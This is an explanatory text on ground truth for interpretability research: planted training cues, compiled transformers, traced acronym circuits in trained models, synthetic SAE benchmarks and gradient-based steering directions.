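SAEBench's absorption score uses a probe's direction as its standard for the letter, but a probe can't show how a model finds the letter or whether the model uses it. The mechanism is the hardest of the three kinds of ground truth to obtain. Researchers have come closer to it by planting a cue in a network's training data, by building a network around a program they wrote, and by generating activations from features they chose. They have also traced mechanisms in ordinary trained models, but their knowledge of those mechanisms comes from other interpretability methods.

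### A planted character

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, studied small networks that predict grammatical properties of a single word, such as whether a Spanish word is singular or plural. These networks read words one character at a time, so attribution gives scores to letters instead of latents.

Their method, contextual decomposition, splits each value $z$ inside the network into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen set of characters and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else:

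$$z = \beta + \gamma$$

A convolutional network slides small filters along the word. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring characters, which can be split exactly into parts. The ReLU that follows is harder to split because it acts on the total. The method adds the parts in every possible order, records how much the ReLU's output changes when each part is added, and averages the changes for each part.

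Suppose the chosen characters contribute 3 and the rest −2, so the ReLU's output is 1. If the 3 arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 3. If it arrives second, it raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is 2. Other attribution methods divide the same output differently:

| Method | Chosen characters | Everything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
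| Ablation | 1 | −2 | −1 |

All three rows are correct by their own definitions, so arithmetic alone can't settle which method to trust. Godin and colleagues therefore tested theirs on a cue they controlled:

1. Take Spanish words labelled singular or plural.
2. During training, put an artificial character in front of each singular word with probability $p$, and in front of each plural word with probability $1 - p$.
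3. In the test, put the character in front of every singular word.
4. Count the attribution as correct if the artificial character contributes more to the answer "singular" than any other character does.

Godin and colleagues lowered $p$ from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, trained five networks at each step, and used 112 test words. They chose singular words because their endings vary, whereas Spanish plurals nearly always end in S, a cue that would compete strongly with the planted one.

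At $p = 1$, the network classified every singular word correctly. The artificial character always had the highest contribution, and the word's real ending was irrelevant. As $p$ fell, the real ending had the highest contribution more often. At $p = 0.5$, the artificial character was equally common in both classes, and its contribution became irrelevant.

The accuracy means little without the planting probability. If the two classes are equally common, a marked word in the training data is singular with probability $p$. At $p = 0.6$ the mark is a poor cue, but a network that relied on it alone would still classify every marked word as singular and get 100 per cent on the test, where all the singular words carry the mark. A network that ignored the mark and classified perfectly from the endings would get the same accuracy. At $p = 0.5$, a correct answer has to come from the real letters or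 from luck, so a high attribution score for the artificial character would be an error.

Testing several values of $p$ also catches a method that always favours the first character, because it would look perfect at $p = 1$ and fail at $p = 0.5$. At values in between, nobody knows how much weight the network should give to the mark. If the attribution to the mark falls at $p = 0.7$, the network may have learned to rely on the endings, or the method may have failed to detect the network's use of the mark. Removing the mark from each test word and checking whether the answer changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

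Even at $p = 1$, the design shows which cue was sufficient, but the network could in principle have used the endings as well. The mechanism is nearly known because a perfect cue in a fixed position is much easier to learn than the alternatives. The experiment covers only the convolutional network, although the study also applied contextual decomposition to a recurrent one.

On ordinary words, the study compared the attributions with segments that linguists had marked by hand, such as the feminine A and plural S in "económicas". When it considered only unbroken strings of letters, the marked segment was among the two highest-scoring strings in 76 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the language and network. The disagreements are hard to interpret. For example, in the Swedish plural "kronor", the recurrent network's highest-scoring pair of letters was K and R, ahead of the correct suffix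 "or". The method may have been wrong, or the network may really have combined a letter of the stem with one of the suffix.

The evidence a network uses for a grammatical feature sometimes reasonably differs from the marker linguists identify. The Swedish suffix "na" marks definiteness, but it follows only plural endings, so it is strong evidence that a word is plural. A test that counted "na" as a mistake would penalise an attribution method for describing the network correctly. With the planted character, the researchers had decided in advance what the evidence would be.

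### A program built into the weights

A planted cue fixes what a network has reason to learn, while a compiled network fixes how it computes the answer. Tracr, a compiler released by DeepMind researchers in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its example programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". If $s_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is "x" and 0 otherwise, the output at position $t$ is

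$$y_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i$$

A transformer can do this in two steps. A feed-forward layer first writes $s_i$ into the residual stream at each position. An attention head then attends equally to every position up to the current one and copies $s_i$ from each. Attention weights add up to 1, so the head's output is the average:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
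| $s_i$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For the output at position 4, the gradient with respect to each $s_i$ is 1/4. Activation times gradient gives the two "x" tokens 0.25 each and the other two tokens zero. Setting the values to zero one at a time gives the same scores, and so do integrated gradients, because the output depends linearly on the $s_i$. An attribution method that fails here probably has a bug, but passing is only weak evidence that it would work on a network whose parts interact.

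The program is more useful for showing that zero ablation can't reveal when an absence influenced the answer. Ablating $s_2$ changes nothing because it is already zero, like an inactive SAE latent. Yet the "a" at position 2 matters, since replacing it with "x" would raise the final output from 0.5 to 0.75.

The replacement value matters just as much for the attention head. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the answer from 0.5 to 0, which correctly shows that the head supplies the whole answer. Many researchers instead replace a component's output with its average over a dataset. If that average were 0.5, the replacement would not change the answer for this sequence, and the head would look unimportant. Testing many sequences with different fractions of "x" avoids this mistake.

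Circuit-finding methods search for the components and connections that produce a behaviour. Because the compiler's output is available, researchers can score these methods much as they score a classifier. If the true circuit has four connections and a method returns six, including all four, its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is 67 per cent. Researchers cannot compute these scores for " dog" in Gemma-2-2B because nobody has a list of the true connections.

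A compiler can give each variable its own direction in the residual stream and leave unused weights at zero, whereas a trained model packs many features into overlapping directions and often has several components that do similar work. This makes a compiled network easier to analyse, but some methods may be less accurate on it, since an approximation that works on the smooth, noisy activations of trained models could be inaccurate on values that are always exactly 0 or 1.

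InterpBench is a 2024 collection of small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known programs, many of them taken from Tracr. The training swaps activations between inputs. For example, if the program computes the proportion of x's, the answer is 0.5 for "x a c x" and 0.25 for "a a a x". When the output of the head that computes this proportion is copied from the second run into the first, the program implies an answer of 0.25, and the network is trained towards that answer. When the swapped value goes to a component outside the intended circuit, the network is trained to keep the answer at 0.5.

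The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and the answer key still applies to the extent that the training succeeded. Unlike ordinary models, however, these networks were trained to confine each program to assigned components. A method that finds a single compact circuit in them could therefore still miss much of a letter mechanism that a language model has spread over many heads.

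### Acronyms in trained models

Acronym completion is one of the few letter tasks for which researchers have traced a mechanism in a trained language model. After "Chief Executive Officer (", the model should continue with C, E and O. To do this, it must identify the first letter of each word, as in the first-letter task, and keep track of which word comes next.

In 2024, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo traced how GPT-2 Small produces three-letter acronyms. They identified a circuit of eight of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these heads into three groups by role. The most important heads move letter information from the words to the position where the model writes the next letter. They choose the right word using positional information that spreads through the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

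The fraction program shows how a mask that limits attention to the current and earlier tokens can reveal position. If only the first token is "x", the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A later layer could read the position from these averages, although no component stored it as a number. A trained head may encode position differently.

The main way to check such a circuit is to intervene on it. One option is patching, as in the experiment that located the letter in Gemma-2-2B, but on individual heads. If a head carries the third letter, copying its output from a prompt with "Manager" into one with "Officer" should make the model more likely to write M instead of O, while the first two letters stay the same. Another option is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the remaining heads still produce acronyms.

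Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) traces how a model completes an acronym, using features instead of attention heads. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model outputs "DAG". The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable approximation, whose sparse features resemble SAE latents, and used attribution to graph how the features influence one another. In the graph, features for the words "digital", "analytics" and "group" lead to features that promote D, A and G in their places, and these support the final answer. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the later features and the answer changed as predicted.

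The two studies describe different models in different units, so neither can confirm or refute the other. The heads show how letter information moves through the model, and the features show what the model represents along the way. The studies also differ in what the model has to know. A head can copy a word's capital letter directly if the tokenizer splits it off as its own token, but if "Digital" is one token, the model must first retrieve the fact that it starts with D.

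Both mechanisms were found using interpretability methods. A successful intervention is good evidence that a component matters, but it can't show that the circuit is complete, since ablations can miss duplicate components. Judging attribution methods against a traced circuit also favours those that resemble the method used to trace it. For example, a new gradient-based method might match an attribution graph because both make the same approximation error. If the two differed, it would be sensible to intervene again on the disputed component rather than assume that the published circuit is right.

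### Activations with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces a language model's activations with artificial ones, generated from 16,384 features whose directions and values are known. Researchers can therefore compare what an SAE learns with the complete set of true features. The data contains no letters, but many of its features are related in the way "short" is related to "starts with S". The setup is a much larger version of the four-feature toy model that demonstrated absorption.

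The program produces each activation in roughly these steps:

1. Decide which features are present. Some are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together.
2. Give each present feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5.
3. Remove every child feature whose parent is absent, and keep at most one child of any parent.
4. Multiply each remaining feature's direction by its strength and add the results, plus a constant vector.

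A child's strength also depends on its parent's strength. The standard dataset has 128 family trees. Each tree starts with one general feature and branches three times, with four children per feature, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children. An activation contains 34 features on average.

The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the features must overlap. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Activations have an average length of 28, and the projection of a vector of that length onto a random direction is typically about 1 (28/√768). An SAE must therefore distinguish a feature with a strength of 4 or 5 from a background of about 1 that the other features produce by chance. The four-feature model had no such noise because its directions were at right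 angles.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to a feature and measure its precision, recall and F1. They also find the best one-to-one matching between the SAE's decoder directions and the true feature directions, and report the average cosine of the matched pairs. None of these scores requires a probe or a labelled word list.

Absorption is then simple to recognise. Suppose a parent's latent does not activate when any of the four children is present, and a child is present in half of the parent's cases. The latent's recall is 50 per cent. If it never activates without the parent, its precision is 100 per cent and its F1 is 0.67. In a first-letter test, an inactive latent could mean that the model encodes the letter weakly or that the probe was wrong, but here the data generator records that the parent was present, and how strongly.

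The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are presumably also too narrow to capture everything the model represents. An SAE whose latents perfectly matched 4,096 features would get the maximum score for direction even though it left out the other three quarters of the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds at each value. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 and the best-matching directions, even though they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. The same pattern had appeared on language models. This result supports the idea that the low absorption of Matryoshka SAEs on letters reflects better latents and isn't only a product of the probe. However, two thirds of the artificial features belong to hierarchies, which may favor Matryoshka SAEs because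 their design makes the first latents learn general features. Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents never activated.

Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with better reconstructions but poor latents. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains unexplained. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, these SAEs exploit the noise from overlapping features. A latent can reduce the error by fitting a chance combination of directions that corresponds to no single feature. A researcher who measured only reconstruction error on a language model could easily mistake this for progress.

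None of the designs recovered the features perfectly, even though the data satisfies the main assumption behind SAEs, that an activation is a sum of feature directions. The paper describes the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a real model, but success wouldn't show that the design works there.

Letters would probably be harder in at least one respect, because each artificial feature has at most one parent, the same restriction that makes "short" awkward for a Tree SAE. Each parent also has only four children, whereas thousands of tokens begin with S. The software lets users change the hierarchy, so a researcher could give one parent several hundred rare children and measure how absorption grows. That would be closer to the first-letter task, and the true features would still be known.

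### Detecting a feature and steering with it

All of these tests assume that a method should find one correct feature or component, but in a trained model the best direction for recognising a feature might not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared directions for these two uses on 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to nine billion parameters.

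In one task, the model reads a sequence of letters and short words, such as "j pear green j pear green j", and should continue with "pear". The vocabulary consists of the 26 lower-case letters and 24 short words, and the test sequences use tokens that don't appear in the training sequences. The letters are ordinary visible tokens, so the task doesn't involve spelling. The rule for the correct answer is known exactly, but it isn't known where the model carries it out.

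Drechsel and Herbold built each feature from pairs of completions, a correct one such as "pear" and a wrong one such as "green". In the simplest version, the direction is the average difference between the two:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(F_i - A_i)$$

$F_i$ is the model's signal for the correct completion of example $i$, and $A_i$ is its signal for the wrong one. The signal can be the activation, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. For each signal, a second method replaces averaging with a small network that learns the direction through a single hidden unit.

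The detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the worst result among several measures of how well the feature separates correct completions from ordinary text and from wrong completions. The steering score is the average of how far the probability of the correct answer rises when the feature is strengthened and how far it falls when the feature is weakened. Only edits that left the model's general ability to predict text almost intact were allowed.

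Averaged over all tasks and models, the mean difference in activations was best for detection, and the mean difference in parameter gradients was best for steering. Directions from existing SAEs had the weakest steering effect. Using activation gradients instead of activations roughly doubled the steering effect, even though both methods add a vector to the same activations.

The letter sequences don't follow the average pattern. This table gives the best of the six methods for five of the models, with the mean difference in activations for comparison:

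| Model | Best detector | Best for steering | Activations, mean: detection | Activations, mean: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | parameter gradients, mean: 0.73 | parameter gradients, mean: 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 | activation gradients, learned: 0.83 | parameter gradients, learned: 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-1B | parameter gradients, mean: 0.98 | parameter gradients, learned: 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
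| Qwen-3.5-2B | activation gradients, mean: 0.95 | parameter gradients, mean: 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | parameter gradients, mean: 0.98 | activation gradients, mean: 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Gradients were best for both uses in all five models, but the best version differed between the two uses except in Pythia-70M. No method steered that model to any useful extent.

A likely reason is that "pear" is correct only because of what came before it, so the word's own activation may contain only a weak sign of whether it fits. The gradient depends on how the completion compares with the model's prediction, which already takes the sequence into account. A gradient detector may therefore partly detect that the model gave the word a high probability. "Starts with D" is a fixed property of a word, so activations could well remain the better detector for first letters.

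The general advantage of gradients for steering also has a partly technical explanation. Steering has to act before the model produces a completion, but activations distinguish two completions only once the completion is in the text. Gradients are available at the position before the completion. This is less of a problem in the first-letter task because the subject token comes before the answer, and a probe can decode the letter there.

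The choice of layer also affects the results. Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer that gave the best detection and also used it for steering. On new examples, the chosen layer gave better detection than all layers combined in 83.7 per cent of comparisons, but better steering in only 52.6 per cent. When they used all layers for every method, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activations, while parameter gradients remained the strongest for steering.

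This is a reason to be careful in first-letter experiments with the usual procedure of fitting a probe, finding the SAE latent closest to it and editing that latent. The direction is chosen for how well it detects the letter but is then tested by steering. If the letter swap fails, a gradient-based direction at the same layer might still succeed, which would show that the model's answer can be changed at that layer and that the first direction was a poor choice. It would also help to choose the layer for the swap separately, using words that are not in the final test.
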